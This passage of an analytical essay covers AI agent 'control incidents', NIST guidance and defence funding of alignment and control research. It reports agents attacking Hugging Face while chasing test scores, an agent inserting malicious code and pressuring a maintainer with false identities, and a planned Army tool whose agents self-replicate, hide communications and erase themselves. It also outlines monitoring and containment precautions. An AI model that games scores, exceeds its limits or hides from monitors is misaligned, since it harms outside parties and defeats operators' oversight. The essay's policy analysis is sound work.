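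Someone planning for misalignment would have been more likely to expect an agent to seek a good score by forbidden means. OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Lebanon24 summarises. That article describes the attack as a search for solutions to problems the agents could not solve. METR's independent investigation, published in August, concluded that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand how the test was scored. Both explanations involve a test score and no hostility towards Hugging Face. But a planner thinking mostly about cheating might have worried about an invalid test result and overlooked the danger to another company.

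The incident was not unique. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions on real online systems in 10 of 122 test runs that July, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. It had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure does not show how often ordinary products misbehave.

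In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two American security agencies published voluntary guidance that gives such events their own category, "control incidents". In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action does not count as uninstructed if an adversary caused it through a backdoored model or hidden instructions. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI.

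The definition separates the causes, but most of the recommended precautions come from security. Operators should give agents as little access as possible, plant decoys that reveal an escape, and have people attack the monitoring software before relying on it. They should also treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor. The best argument that planning for an attacker also covers misalignment is that an operator can take all these precautions without deciding whether the agent is misaligned.

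The distinction matters more when investigating an incident afterwards. Investigators who find evidence of a planted backdoor will look into the supplier and the training data, but if the AI attacked without being instructed to, they will examine its reward scheme. Early on, they may not know which occurred, so they need to preserve evidence for both. NIST is considering separate parts in its general guidance for cybersecurity incidents and for harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

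In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that NIST's guidance is written for the organisations running the agents. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His company sells security services, but his point is sound, because a company in Hugging Face's position has to defend itself without knowing why an agent is attacking.

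### What a defence customer adds

A defence agency can connect researchers with users who must decide whether to rely on a system. Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, is deciding which tasks its AI agents may do alone and which a person must check. Its commander said in October 2026 that a human still oversees all of this work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. Decisions like these would test a control method much better than another laboratory benchmark would, if researchers could see the results.

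Defence agencies are also used to paying independent teams to challenge the work they fund. DARPA's new programme on weaknesses in financial and energy markets bars its modelling and repair teams from joining the evaluation team, as The Vanguard USA's *DARPA IMR program targets weaknesses in market designs* reports. Alignment research needs the same separation, because a team that plants a hidden aim in a model should not also judge its own detector. Funders without a military customer also support this kind of challenge. The philanthropically funded Trojan competition set attackers against defenders, and ARIA pays for a Red Team. DARPA's fairly steady total budget can also support expensive tests.

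The same customer may want systems that are harder to control. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, a planned Army tool whose agents would copy themselves to other devices, hide their communications and erase themselves after an attack. According to a project page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". It is unclear whether a working version exists. Containment researchers try to prevent almost exactly these behaviours, so the Army would need very reliable limits on where such an agent could go. The Army could become an unusually demanding user of control research, or it could come to treat oversight as an obstacle.

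### Who stays away, and which questions go unasked

Some researchers will not work for the military. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon AI team, and Google let the contract lapse. The protest shows such objections can affect a project, but it is weak evidence of how many alignment researchers would refuse military funding for a control method that civilians could also use.

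Eligibility rules exclude others who might be willing. AI Forge is for research teams led by American universities. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* publicised the programme's request for information to readers of the alignment forum LessWrong. The request allowed one response per university, authorised by a senior official. An independent researcher or a small non-profit would need a university partner. DARPA's market programme requires every performer and subcontractor to have a cybersecurity certificate before receiving an award. Such rules protect sensitive work, but they favour established institutions in a field where many researchers belong to small organisations. ARIA has no military customer, so it should more easily attract people who object to defence work.

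National problems don't always involve an enemy. XAI, SAIL-ON and CAML all studied ordinary failures, and AI Forge now includes misalignment. DARPA's earlier focus on attackers also made sense when most of the systems it studied were image classifiers, which had little opportunity to pursue their own aims. But an agency may start too late if it waits until a customer needs an answer.

A customer's needs can also settle a question before the research begins. Several of AI Forge's challenges ask for control that does not reduce a system's mission performance, which leaves little room for a method that is safer but much slower. The agenda also holds that the operational benefits of continual learning, in which a model keeps changing while in use, outweigh its risks. Researchers may therefore propose ways to make such learning safer, but someone who suspects that certain military systems should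 not learn in the field at all would probably need another funder.
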